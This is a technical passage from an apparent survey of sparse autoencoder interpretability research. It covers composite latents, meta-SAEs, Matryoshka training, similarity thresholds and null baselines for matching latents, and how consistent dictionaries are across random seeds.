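*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives a more practical example of missing latents. The researchers used SAEs to search for correlations that they had planted in text datasets. A Gemma 2 2B SAE of width 16,384 recovered none of them, probably because it often lacked the relevant latents. An SAE of width 65,536 did better than the narrower one on a separate task, describing how two datasets differ. No latent in the narrower SAE had a label containing "Croatian" or "Slavic". However,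 the labels were existing ones from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of latents, so a latent for Croatian text could have been present under a vaguer description. Stitching latents from the wider SAE that fire on Croatian text into the narrower one would show whether the narrower SAE lacked such a latent or had one with a poor label.

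## Testing whether large-dictionary latents are combinations of smaller ones

Leask and colleagues found that some latents in larger SAEs link to several latents in a smaller one in the stitching graph. If a larger SAE only refined a smaller one, each of its latents would link to at most one latent in the smaller SAE. If the latents with several links are composites of smaller units, a dictionary that contains them isn't atomic.

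### Why sparsity rewards combinations

Take the network with three colours and three shapes again. Suppose it uses six perpendicular directions, and every input has one colour and one shape, each at strength 1. A dictionary can have six separate latents or nine combined ones. For a blue square, they compare as follows:

| | Six separate latents | Nine combined latents |
|---|---|---|
| Active latents | 2 | 1 |
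| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of activations | 2 | 1.41 |
| Highest cosine with another latent in the dictionary | 0 | 0.5 |

The combined latent has the direction (blue + square)/√2, so it fires at √2 ≈ 1.41. Merging the two latents lowers the L1 penalty by 29% without losing accuracy. In a TopK SAE, merging them instead frees up one active latent.

The incentive to combine colour and shape exists even if the two are statistically independent. Composition differs in this way from absorption, which requires a specific feature that never occurs without a general one. Ten colours and ten shapes need 20 separate latents or 100 combined ones, so composites should be more common in wide dictionaries. In the small example, the nine combined directions span only five dimensions, one fewer than the six separate ones, so the wider dictionary has more latents but covers no new dimensions.

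### What cosine sorting makes of a blend

An equal blend of $k$ perpendicular directions has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{k}$ with each of them. Sorting latents by maximum cosine therefore gives:

| Directions blended | Cosine with each | Class at 0.7 (GPT-2) | Class at 0.4 (Gemma) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.707 | Reconstruction | Reconstruction |
| 3 | 0.577 | Novel | Reconstruction |
| 6 | 0.408 | Novel | Reconstruction |
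| 7 | 0.378 | Novel | Novel |

At the GPT-2 threshold, a blend of two directions only just counts as a reconstruction latent, and blends of three or more count as novel even though the smaller dictionary already has all their parts. The stitching results limit how much this matters for GPT-2, because nearly all the novel latents lowered the error. The smaller SAE therefore can't already have been reconstructing most of those directions well, even where it had the parts.

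The stitching graph also misses most blends of two latents from the smaller dictionary. To link to both, a blend needs a cosine above 0.7 with each. If the two are perpendicular, the blend's direction must be within about 0.6 degrees of their midpoint. A blend with cosines of 0.8 and 0.6 links only to the first and looks like an ordinary refinement of it. No latent can link to three perpendicular latents, because its squared cosines with them can't add up to more than 1.

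Most latents with several links must therefore have parts that overlap with each other. If two small-dictionary latents have a cosine of 0.3, their equal blend has a cosine of 0.81 with each, well above the threshold. The number of latents with several links is thus a poor estimate of the number of composites.

### Projecting onto several latents at once

A better test is to measure how much of a large-dictionary latent lies in the span of several small-dictionary latents. If $d'$ is the latent's unit direction and the columns of $D_S$ are the chosen small-dictionary directions, the share of its squared length in their span is

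$$\left\| D_S\,(D_S^{\top} D_S)^{-1} D_S^{\top}\, d' \right\|^2$$

When the chosen directions are perpendicular, this is the sum of the squared cosines. The blend of three directions scores 3 × 0.577² = 1, and a direction perpendicular to all three scores 0.

This test only works if the chosen set of latents is small. Any 768 linearly independent directions span GPT-2 small's whole activation space, so every latent, and even random noise, would score 1. An overcomplete dictionary, which has more latents than coordinates, will usually contain such a set.

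Choosing the best few latents also inflates the score. On average, four directions fixed in advance capture 4/768, or 0.5%, of a random vector's squared length, while the best four out of 3,072 random directions capture about 6%. Chanin and colleagues subtract a projection onto random latents in their measure of feature hedging. A similar control here should also select the best latents for the random vector.

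Matching pursuit is a standard way to choose a few directions that together approximate a target. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) describes it as repeatedly picking the direction that best explains what remains of the target, then subtracting that direction's contribution. Orthogonal matching pursuit also refits the coefficients of all the picks at each step. Suppose the target is (0, 1) and the dictionary contains (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Matching pursuit picks (0.6, 0.8) first, then gives (1, 0) a coefficient of −0.48, and explains 87% of the target. The orthogonal version explains all of it. If coefficients can't be negative, as in an ordinary SAE, no combination explains more than 64%. So whether a latent counts as a combination depends on how many parts we allow and whether we can subtract them.

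### Meta-SAEs

Leask and colleagues let a second SAE find the parts. A meta-SAE takes the decoder directions of an ordinary SAE as its training data, in place of the language model's activations, and reconstructs each direction from a few meta-latents:

$$d_i \approx b + \sum_{k} g_k(d_i)\, v_k$$

Here $v_k$ is the direction of meta-latent $k$, $g_k(d_i)$ is its activation on latent $i$, and $b$ is a bias. The researchers trained the meta-SAE on the 49,152 latents of the GPT-2 SAE for 2,000 epochs. It had 2,304 meta-latents, and the BatchTopK rule selected about four per latent. The average meta-latent is therefore active on about 85 latents, so it can't simply copy one of them.

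The meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variance of the decoder directions. Some of the decompositions were:

| Latent | Meta-latents |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | Famous people, science, German, astronomy, electricity, an initial capital E |
| Rugby | Ireland, sports activities, sports leagues, actions in general, an initial R |
| Android | Operating systems, mobile phones, cities in California |

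Most of these are sensible, but not all of them are parts of the concept in the way that "blue" is part of "blue square". Californian cities presumably appear because texts about Android also discuss California's technology industry.

To test the decompositions more systematically, the researchers had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, write explanations of the latents and meta-latents. They then showed it the explanations of the meta-latents active on one latent and asked it to pick that latent's explanation out of five. It picked correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, against 20% expected by chance. Assuming it guessed at random whenever it couldn't identify the explanation, it identified about 66% without guessing.

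This is good evidence that the meta-latents carry meaning, but the test was easier because the four wrong options came from random latents. "Sports activities" alone would usually identify rugby. Using the latent's nearest neighbours as wrong options would show whether the decomposition distinguishes rugby from other sports. The meta-latent explanations also drew on examples from every latent on which the meta-latent fires, including the one being tested, which may have made the right answer slightly easier to identify.

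Many meta-latents also closely match latents in the ordinary SAE of width 3,072, which was trained on activations, not on the larger dictionary. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with the nearest direction from an ordinary SAE of similar size and retrained the meta-SAE's encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse. This is the most direct evidence that large-dictionary latents are combinations of smaller ones, because it uses the smaller dictionary's own directions. It also suggests that decomposing large latents directly into the latents of an existing small SAE would give broadly similar results without training a meta-SAE.

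### What the decomposition leaves open

The meta-SAE left almost 45% of the variance unexplained, whereas a perfect composite like "blue square" would leave none. If the average decoder direction is close to zero, explaining 55% of the variance corresponds to a typical cosine of about 0.74 between a latent and its reconstruction, barely above the 0.7 that counts as a match in stitching. The remainder could be more shared parts, or something specific to Einstein that no combination of general concepts supplies. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, accepts that Einstein may still warrant a latent.

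Atomic features could also be partly decomposable if, as Bricken and colleagues conjectured, the model gives related features similar directions. Suppose three atomic features have pairwise cosines of 0.5. The direction midway between them has a cosine of 0.82 with each, so a single meta-latent along it explains 67% of each feature. This is higher than the figure for the GPT-2 SAE, even though none of the three features is made of the others. A meta-SAE detects shared directions, which can have causes other than composition.

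So the 55% needs a baseline. The same meta-SAE could be trained on random vectors whose coordinates have the same variances and correlations as those of the decoder directions. This would show how much of the 55% comes from a few coordinates in which all the latents vary.

Even an exact decomposition wouldn't show that the language model uses the parts separately. Suppose a later neuron computes $\max(0,\ \text{blue} + \text{square} - 1.5)$. With both features at strength 1 it outputs 0.5, and with only one of them it outputs 0. This neuron responds only to the combination, even though the direction for "blue square" is the sum of two parts.

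*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) proposes a way to test for this. It keeps or removes subsets of the SAE's contributions to an activation, holds the rest of the activation fixed, and measures the model's response $R$. Two contributions $a$ and $b$ have additive effects if

$$R(\{a,b\}) - R(\varnothing) = \big[R(\{a\}) - R(\varnothing)\big] + \big[R(\{b\}) - R(\varnothing)\big]$$

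In the neuron example, the left side is 0.5 and the right side is 0. Researchers could apply the same test to meta-latents. For example, removing the "German" part of the Einstein latent should weaken predictions about Germany and leave predictions about physics mostly intact.

Many latents in the wide GPT-2 SAE share directions, and latents from much smaller SAEs capture a good part of what they share. I think this is enough to reject the idea that each latent is an unrelated basic unit, but not to conclude that the meta-latents are the basic units, since they come from another SAE whose width and sparsity the researchers also had to choose.

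### Matryoshka SAEs

If composition comes from the training objective, a different objective might prevent it. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train one SAE to work at several widths at once. They fix a list of widths $\mathcal{M}$ and require the first $m$ latents to reconstruct the activation without the others, for each $m$ in the list:

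$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \Big\| x - b_{dec} - \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i \Big\|_2^2$$

They also add a standard term that keeps latents from falling out of use. For Gemma 2 2B, the widths were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536.

In the colour and shape example, suppose the inner dictionary has six latents and the full one has fifteen. If the inner latents are the separate colours and shapes, both dictionaries reconstruct a blue square exactly. If the SAE instead uses only a "blue square" latent from the outer part, the full reconstruction is still exact, but the inner one is empty and has a squared error of 2. The objective therefore favours separate latents, unless the gain in sparsity outweighs this error. If the inner dictionary had nine latents, however, all nine combinations would fit inside it and avoid this error, so a Matryoshka SAE discourages combinations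 only when there are too many to fit in its inner levels.

At an L0 of 40, the Gemma results compare with a BatchTopK SAE as follows:

| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of activations explained | 70% | 72% |
| Absorption rate on first-letter tasks | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |

Training took about 50% longer. To measure composition, Bussmann and colleagues took each latent's highest cosine similarity with another latent in the same SAE and averaged these values. The average was substantially lower for the Matryoshka SAEs. *Tree SAE* (2026) uses the same measure. It works in the colour and shape example, where it is 0 for separate latents and 0.5 for combined ones. But duplicate latents also raise it, and a dictionary containing only "blue square" and "red circle" would score 0 even though both latents are combinations.

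Bussmann and colleagues also repeated the meta-SAE test on a separate Matryoshka SAE of width 36,864 and a BatchTopK SAE of the same width and similar sparsity. With a quarter as many meta-latents as latents and four active on average, the meta-SAE explained 42% of the variance for the Matryoshka SAE and 55% for the BatchTopK SAE. The difference shows that the training objective causes some of the sharing. The 55% isn't directly comparable with the earlier GPT-2 figure, because that meta-SAE had only about a twentieth as many meta-latents as latents.

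The remaining 42% could mean that many latents are still composites, or that the model's features share directions. Lower sharing also doesn't guarantee better units. On models trained to play chess and Othello, where the board gives a list of known features, Matryoshka SAEs did no better than other designs.

Chanin and colleagues show that the inner levels of a Matryoshka SAE mix correlated features into their latents, as any narrow SAE does. Matryoshka training therefore reduces absorption but increases this mixing, which is called hedging. Absorption adds a negative component of the specific features to a general latent's encoder, while hedging adds a positive one.

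Chanin and colleagues therefore weight the levels differently. In a toy model with one general feature and three specific ones, giving the inner level a quarter of the outer level's weight almost cancelled the two effects. On Gemma 2 2B, giving each level about 0.75 times the weight of the next wider one beat ordinary SAEs and equally weighted Matryoshka SAEs on several benchmarks. But one weight per level can't correct every latent, because different features need different weights. The latents a Matryoshka SAE learns therefore depend on the chosen widths and weights.

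### Training against decomposition

Levinson turns the meta-SAE from a test into part of the training. A meta-SAE learns alongside the main SAE, and the main SAE pays a penalty for every direction $d_i$ that the meta-SAE reconstructs well:

$$p_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|d_i - \hat{d}_i\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

With $\sigma^2 = 1$ and directions of length 1, the penalty is 1 if the meta-SAE reconstructs a direction perfectly and 0.37 if it reconstructs nothing. On GPT-2 large, the best of nine settings reduced the average correlation between latents' firing by 7.5%. That setting also raised scores for automatically written explanations by 7.6%, from 0.230 to 0.248, but increased the reconstruction error by 9.3%. The strongest penalty instead made the latents fire together more. Levinson describes results on Gemma 2 9B as only directional, because those SAEs hadn't fully converged.

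These gains are weaker than they first appear. The ordinary SAE used for comparison had a mean correlation of 0.00227, but four other ordinary SAEs averaged about 0.00215. The penalised SAE's mean correlation was about 0.00210, only 2% below the average of those four. Explanation scores improved for just 51.6% of matched latents.

The examples don't clearly show greater atomicity either. One ordinary latent fired on "too" in the senses of both "excessively" and "also". The penalised SAE had a latent for each sense, but their explanation scores were 0.681 and 0.174, compared with 0.727 for the original. Separating two senses of a word is also different from breaking Einstein into scientist, German and famous person. A more direct test would train a new meta-SAE on both finished dictionaries, using several meta-dictionary sizes, and check whether the penalised latents are still harder to decompose.

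## Which similarity scores count as a match

Most match rates for SAEs depend on a threshold, usually a cosine similarity of 0.7, that classifies each pair of latents as a match or not. Whether a threshold is good depends on what a match should predict. Two matching latents might be closer than chance would make them, share most of their direction, replace each other in a reconstruction, or respond to the same concept. Each standard leads to its own threshold, and a pair can easily meet one standard and fail another.

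### What chance produces

Suppose we compare one latent with $m$ random directions in $n$ dimensions. Each cosine is roughly normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{n}$, so at most about $m\,e^{-nt^2/2}$ of the directions have a cosine above $t$. This number falls to 1 at

$$t \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{n}}$$

which is a rough estimate of the best cosine that chance supplies. It runs a little high, as a more exact calculation shows:

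| Latents (m) | Dimensions (n) | Formula | More exact average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 768 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 98,304 | 768 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| 64 | 64 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| 256 | 64 | 0.42 | 0.34 |

The first two rows correspond to the narrowest and widest SAEs that Leask and colleagues trained on GPT-2 small. Making the dictionary 128 times wider hardly changes the result, because the result depends only on the logarithm of $m$. In 768 dimensions, a random direction has a cosine above 0.4 with a given latent less than once in $10^{29}$ tries, so random directions are very unlikely to produce matches at a threshold of either 0.4 or 0.7. Taking absolute values, as PW-MCC does, effectively doubles the number of candidates, which also makes little difference.

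High similarity by chance is a bigger problem in low-dimensional spaces. The TinyStories-1M SAEs of Suvorikova and colleagues have 64 latents in 64 dimensions. Their mean nearest-neighbour cosine was 0.435, compared with 0.29 for random directions, so unrelated dictionaries would get much of that score. *PhysSAE* (2026) applies SAEs to neural networks that solve physics equations, and treats a mean matched cosine of about 0.35 as a sign that different seeds find different but equally valid decompositions. With 256 latents in 64 dimensions, random directions would score nearly as high. Before calling two decompositions equally valid, one would want to compare their score with that of random directions in a layer of the same size.

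### Stricter controls

The formula assumes that directions are spread evenly over the whole space, but in real dictionaries they aren't. Suppose every latent in two dictionaries has a cosine of 0.6 with one shared direction and is otherwise random. The cosine between any two latents is then 0.36 plus 0.64 times the cosine between two random directions. With 768 latents in 768 dimensions, a latent's best match has a cosine of about 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.13 = 0.44. Every latent would have a match at a threshold of 0.4, although the dictionaries share only that one direction.

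A better null (a comparison in which any matches are false) keeps this unevenness. One option is to draw random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the trained decoder directions, rescale them to length 1 and match them as usual. The share that passes the threshold estimates the rate of false matches. This estimate will still be too low if the real dictionaries contain groups of latents with similar directions, because random vectors with matched covariance won't form such groups. For example, a latent for Monday might have a cosine of 0.75 with the other dictionary's latent for Tuesday. Checking whether a latent's best match is clearly closer than its second best would help catch these false matches.

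In addition to the controls with random decoders and shuffled partners, Li trained surrogate SAEs on Gaussian vectors with the same covariance as the vision model's activations. When Li matched ordinary latents to latents in these surrogates, none of 2,560 pairs passed the test of similar effects on the output at SigLIP layer 11, and one passed at DINOv2 layer 11. So covariance alone doesn't seem to produce latents with matching effects. However, Li trained no surrogates for DINOv2 layer 6, where the real match rate was lowest and a null would have been most informative. And because the test compares effects on the output, the results don't show how high a decoder cosine can get from covariance alone.

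Another control is to train SAEs on a model that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with randomised weights. In many settings, these SAEs and SAEs trained on the real models got similar scores for reconstruction and for automatically written explanations. Heap and colleagues recommend randomised baselines as a routine check. To apply this check to match rates, one could train two SAEs from different seeds on the same randomised model. If their latents matched as often as those from the real model, the match rate would reflect the text and the training method, and would not be evidence of features the model had learned.

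A dictionary's initial decoder can also serve as a null baseline. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) compares the random initial decoder of an SAE on Pythia-160M with the trained one and finds a mean matched cosine of 0.895, so the decoder barely turned during training. Two runs that started from this decoder and then moved in unrelated directions would have a cosine of about 0.895² ≈ 0.80, well above 0.7, without having learned anything in common. Different seeds bias the cosine downward instead, because decoders that stay close to unrelated starting points will look different.

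### What a cosine leaves out

If two unit directions have cosine $c$, a share $c^2$ of one direction's squared length lies along the other, and the remaining $1-c^2$ is orthogonal to it. At a cosine of 0.7, about half is orthogonal, even though in GPT-2 small that cosine is far too high for chance to explain.

Matching is also not transitive. If two latents each have cosine $c$ with a third, their cosine with each other can be as low as $2c^2-1$:

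| Cosine | Angle | Squared length outside the match | Lowest cosine between two latents that both match a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 66° | 84% | −0.68 |
| 0.70 | 46° | 51% | −0.02 |
| 0.80 | 37° | 36% | 0.28 |
| 0.92 | 23° | 15% | 0.69 |
| 0.96 | 16° | 8% | 0.84 |

At a threshold of 0.7, a latent that blends two perpendicular latents can match both of them. Two counterparts of one latent are guaranteed to match each other at 0.7 only if each has a similarity of about 0.92 or more to that latent. This matters to anyone who links latents across many seeds and treats each linked group as a single feature.

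Geometry can't say how much the part outside matters. It might be noise, or it might lie along directions that later layers ignore.

### Where 0.7 and 0.4 came from

The stitching thresholds that Leask and colleagues chose, 0.7 for GPT-2 small and 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B, mark only the approximate cosine similarity at which adding a latent from the larger SAE stops lowering the smaller SAE's error.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" also includes a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows how well the cosine predicts whether a latent will help or harm. Each point on the curve comes from predicting that all latents below a given threshold will help. The curve plots the share of helpful latents correctly identified against the share of harmful latents wrongly called helpful. Raising the threshold increases both shares. A score with no predictive value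 gives a diagonal line, and a perfect one reaches 100% on the first share while the second is still 0%.

For the GPT-2 SAEs of widths 768 and 1,536, the insertion counts give one point on such a curve. Of the 909 latents that lowered the error, 628 (69%) fall below the 0.7 threshold, as do 29 of the 627 that raised it (5%). If the curve has the usual concave shape, the area under it is at least 0.82, so a randomly chosen helpful latent has a lower cosine than a randomly chosen harmful one at least 82% of the time. Cosine is therefore a good but imperfect predictor of whether a latent helps, and 0.7 is a cautious threshold. Finding nearly all the helpful latents would require a higher threshold, which would also let in more harmful ones.

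The curve describes a particular pair of SAEs, because whether a latent helps depends on what the smaller one already reconstructs. Suppose the smaller SAE has $k$ perpendicular latents that each have cosine $c$ with the new latent, and together they reconstruct all of its contribution that lies in their span. They leave out a fraction $1-kc^2$ along the new direction. Adding the latent helps if this is more than half, which means

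$$c < \frac{1}{\sqrt{2k}}$$

The crossover is 0.71 for one latent, 0.50 for two, 0.41 for three and 0.35 for four. So the Gemma threshold is about what we would expect if three latents typically contributed, though nobody has shown that they do. Shrinkage from the L1 penalty would raise the crossover.

Later studies often use 0.7 for other purposes. Gerasimov and colleagues adopted it from Leask and colleagues to decide whether a latent reappears under another seed, and Peng and colleagues use it as their default for text-embedding models. Ghosh and colleagues applied it to Gemma 2 2B, the model for which the stitching calibration had given 0.4. The original calibration doesn't support 0.7 in these settings, though that doesn't make it a bad choice. A latent can be redundant, adding nothing to a reconstruction, without being identical to another latent.

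Li calibrated thresholds to a stricter target, the test of similar effects on the output. On a separate development setting, the best cutoffs were 0.96 for the decoder cosine and 0.71 for the encoder cosine. Li then fixed them and applied them to the three main settings. There, 11% to 41% of the pairs with both cosines above 0.7 had failed the test, but nearly all the pairs accepted by the new cutoffs passed:

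| Setting | Accepted at 0.96 and 0.71 | Of these, correct | Passing pairs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 255 | 98% | 53 of 304 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 993 | 99.9% | 65 of 1,057 |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half the width | 1,734 | 99% | 71 of 1,790 |

The fitted cutoffs also worked well in other layers, models and widths, although all the SAEs were trained with the same recipe on vision models. This may be partly because the target depends less on the rest of the dictionary. The earlier condition, that decoder cosine times co-activation must reach 0.87, involves only the two latents. A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.96 meets it if the co-activation is at least about 0.9.

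### Whether matched latents have the same meaning

Song and colleagues tested whether a high cosine goes with a shared meaning. They matched latents from two TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, had a language model explain each latent, and asked a language model to rate the similarity of the two explanations from 1 to 10. They averaged the ratings over 20 pairs in each range of cosines:

| Decoder cosine | Pairs in range | Mean rating |
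|---|---|---|
| 0.07–0.11 | 34 | 1.71 |
| 0.11–0.19 | 311 | 2.19 |
| 0.19–0.34 | 975 | 3.27 |
| 0.34–0.58 | 1,423 | 4.12 |
| 0.58–1.00 | 13,640 | 8.28 |

The clear trend is evidence against using a threshold as low as 0.4 to identify shared meaning in this model. It doesn't help in choosing among 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, because all three fall in the top range, which contains 83% of the pairs. The table could look the same even if pairs at 0.65 had ratings near 5 and pairs at 0.95 had ratings near 9. Splitting the range above 0.58 into narrower ranges and collecting a few hundred more ratings would settle this.

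Individual examples are less informative than they look. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose list five pairs of latents in order of increasing cosine similarity. At 0.44, one latent responds to abbreviated places and institutions in legal citations and the other to punctuation. At 0.75, both respond to percent signs, and at 0.97, both respond to adverbs of frequency such as "often". But to show that a run can miss interpretable latents, the researchers selected pairs below 0.7 with one good explanation and one poor one, and pairs above 0.7 with two good ones. This selection makes the contrast at 0.7 sharper than it would be in a random sample.

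Explanations of the same latent also vary. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), a language model explained one Pythia-160M latent five times from different samples of the same corpus. One explanation mentions sections of academic papers, and another mentions technical questions from forums. The average cosine similarity between the five explanations' text embeddings was 0.883. Their simulation scores, which measure how well an explanation predicts a latent's activations, ranged from −0.316 to 0.707. For another latent, nearly identical explanations had scores across almost the whole range.

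Song and colleagues' mean of 8.28 should therefore be compared with a ceiling, such as the rating that two independent explanations of the same latent would receive. If that rating were 8.5, pairs in the top range would be rated almost as similar as a latent is to itself. Heap and colleagues' results also suggest that explanations could agree even when the model has learned nothing. For example, two SAEs on a randomised transformer could both have a latent for the word "the".

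### When summaries disagree

Even with a well-chosen threshold, the choice of summary statistic affects the conclusion. Suppose two dictionaries have ten matched pairs, with cosines of 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.85, 0.68, 0.65, 0.60 and 0.49. Another two dictionaries have ten pairs all at 0.80, which gives the same mean.

| | Mean cosine | Pass at 0.7 | Pass at 0.92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed cosines | 0.80 | 60% | 40% |
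| All at 0.80 | 0.80 | 100% | 0% |

The two comparisons have the same mean similarity, but the second has more matches at a threshold of 0.7 and the first has more at 0.92. Only the first contains any near-exact matches.

In general, if cosines lie between 0 and 1 and have mean $\mu$, the share that reaches a threshold $\theta$ must satisfy

$$\frac{\mu-\theta}{1-\theta} \;\le\; \text{share} \;\le\; \frac{\mu}{\theta}$$

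Song and colleagues report a mean similarity of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs as evidence that high consistency is achievable. With a mean of 0.80, the share of latents that count as matches could be anywhere from 33% to 100% at a threshold of 0.7, and from 0% to 87% at 0.92. Another study could therefore describe the same dictionaries as sharing only 40% of their latents, and both descriptions would be accurate.

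The TinyStories-1M SAEs of Suvorikova and colleagues show a milder version of this in real data. The mean co-activation of nearest neighbours was 0.626 on stories about animals and 0.625 on stories about family, while the share of latents at or above 0.7 fell from 30.9% to 28.7%. The share fell by 7% in relative terms and the mean by only 0.3%, probably because many latents were close to the threshold.

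The score also depends on which latents are counted. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) classes a latent as alive only if its encoder and decoder directions have a cosine above 0.1. Filters like this are reasonable, since a latent that never fires is a leftover from training, but they can change the score considerably. If 20% of latents are dead with match cosines near 0.15 and the rest average 0.90, the mean is 0.90 without the dead latents and 0.75 with them. Scores from two studies with different filters can't be compared directly unless both report how many latents they removed.

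### What a study should report

The full distribution of matched cosines is the most useful result to publish, because readers can calculate any mean or share from it and see whether the choice of threshold matters. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* found separate peaks for close and poor matches. If few latents lie between the peaks, moving the threshold within that gap has little effect on the match rate. If there is instead a single broad peak around 0.7, small changes in the threshold or in training could change the match rate a lot.

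When there is no room to show the full distribution of scores, several summary statistics are better than one. *PhysSAE* gives the mean, the median and the shares above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* gives the mean maximum cosine, the share above 0.7 and a stricter share that also requires the encoders to match. A study should also report the same statistics for a null, because a match rate of 30% means something different if the null gives 0% than if it gives 20%. The null should use the same matching rule and preferably keep the covariance of the real directions.

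Testing several thresholds shows whether a comparison holds regardless of which one is chosen. Li did this for the allowed difference in output effects. Tightening the limit from 0.5 to 0.1 reduced the share of passing pairs from 16.3% to 7.5% at DINOv2 layer 6, and from 74.9% to 61.1% at DINOv2 layer 11 with half the width. The limit strongly affected the rates but did not change the ranking of the settings.

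Match rates also need a breakdown by how often latents fire. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, the mean cosine rose steadily with firing frequency:

| Activations per million tokens | Latents | Mean cosine | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.514 | 0.280 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.742 | 0.295 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.837 | 0.209 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.888 | 0.157 |
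| 26,700–592,000 | 33 | 0.964 | 0.087 |

Frequency is only part of the explanation, since the standard deviations are large and some rare latents match almost perfectly. The mean similarity in the table is 0.83 if every latent counts equally, and roughly 0.90 if latents are weighted by how often they fire, using the geometric midpoint of each frequency range. The weighted mean is closer to what someone sees when reading the active latents on a piece of text, because it describes a typical activation rather than a typical dictionary entry.

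## Dictionaries trained again from a different random start

Training the same SAE twice from different seeds is the most direct test of uniqueness, because only the starting weights have to differ. Paulo and Belrose ran the best-known version of this test in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the output of a feedforward block in Pythia-160M. Both runs used the same 8 billion tokens of the model's training text, in the same order.

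The two SAEs shared only 42% of their latents under the strict rule, which requires the encoder and decoder matchings to agree and both cosines to reach 0.7. The much wider SAEs on Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

Paulo and Belrose then changed one setting at a time on Pythia-160M. The shared fraction fell as the dictionary got wider and as $k$, the number of active latents, increased, but it rose with longer training. It was nearly constant across the middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last layer.

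Two of these effects are evidence against feature absorption as the main cause of the differences between seeds. Absorption gets worse when fewer latents are active and when training runs longer, but both changes made dictionaries from different seeds more similar. Only the effect of width is in the direction expected if absorption were the main cause.

The researchers conclude that SAEs seem to diverge with scale instead of converging. The fraction of latents that two SAEs share does fall as they get wider, but the number they share may still rise. For example, if the fraction falls from 50% to 40% when the width doubles, the number of shared latents rises by 60%.

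### Nine runs instead of two

A latent that is missing from one other run might turn up in a third. To check this, Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs and compared all 36 pairs among the nine. On average, about 35% of an SAE's latents were orphans in all eight comparisons with the other SAEs.

Latents differ greatly in how likely they are to recur in another run. If each had the same 42% chance, only $0.58^8 \approx 1.3\%$ would be missing from all eight other runs, but the actual share is 27 times as high. Roughly a third almost never recur, and the rest recur about 65% of the time on average.

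The nine SAEs contain about 103,000 latents that appear in only one run, more than three times the width of any single dictionary. The share of latents found in only one SAE fell slowly as the researchers added runs. A power law that levels off above zero fitted this decline much better than one that falls to zero. Nine runs give only weak evidence about where the share would level off, but they give no sign that a few more runs would complete the list of latents.

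### Orphans with good explanations

If the orphans were all noise, researchers could discard them and might be left with a unique dictionary. To test whether they are all noise, Paulo and Belrose had a language model explain every latent in two of the SAEs. They scored each explanation by how well it separates 100 texts that activate the latent from 100 that don't. The average score was 0.72, and a quarter of the explanations scored above 0.8.

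Latents that recurred in more runs had higher scores on average, but many that appeared in only one run also scored well. One orphan fires on "the" and other common words in legal and formal text, and its explanation scored 0.91. Its assigned partner in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of 0.27, fires on punctuation and short connecting words, and its explanation scored 0.46.

Keeping only the interpretable latents therefore doesn't make the dictionary unique, and any single run leaves out latents that people would find meaningful. This matters for the more ambitious plan of using SAEs to list all of a model's features and verify from the list that, for example, the model will never lie. If a dictionary has no latent for some kind of deception, another seed might have produced one.

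### How often each latent comes back

Gerasimov and colleagues measured recurrence separately for each latent, using many more runs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 at layer 7, each with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active per token. All saw the same 1 billion tokens in the same order. For latent $i$ of one SAE, the stability is the share of the other 95 that contain a close direction:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j s^{(k)}_{ij} \ge 0.7\Big\}$$

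Here $s^{(k)}_{ij}$ is the decoder cosine of latent $i$ with latent $j$ of SAE $k$, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A latent is unstable if $\hat{p}_i$ is at most 0.05, meaning it recurs in at most 4 of the 95 runs, and stable if $\hat{p}_i$ is at least 0.95, meaning it recurs in at least 91.

By these definitions, 9.8% of latents were unstable and 52.2% were stable. The other 38% fell between the two cutoffs, although the researchers describe relatively few latents as lying in the middle. Since the mean stability was about 0.75, the in-between latents must recur roughly 60% of the time on average.

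Gerasimov and colleagues matched latents by maximum cosine and again by Hungarian matching. Both rules matched 97.8% of the latents that at least one of them matched.

They also repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights. Across a wide range of cosine thresholds, the stable fraction fell sharply and most latents were unstable. Most of the agreement between seeds on the trained GPT-2 therefore depends on what the model learned.

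### Why some studies found more than 90%

The mean stability of 0.75 is also the expected match rate between two of these runs, so it can be compared with the 42% on Pythia. Paulo and Belrose report that two earlier studies, one of them by Leask and colleagues, found that GPT-2 SAEs with different seeds share more than 90% of their latents.

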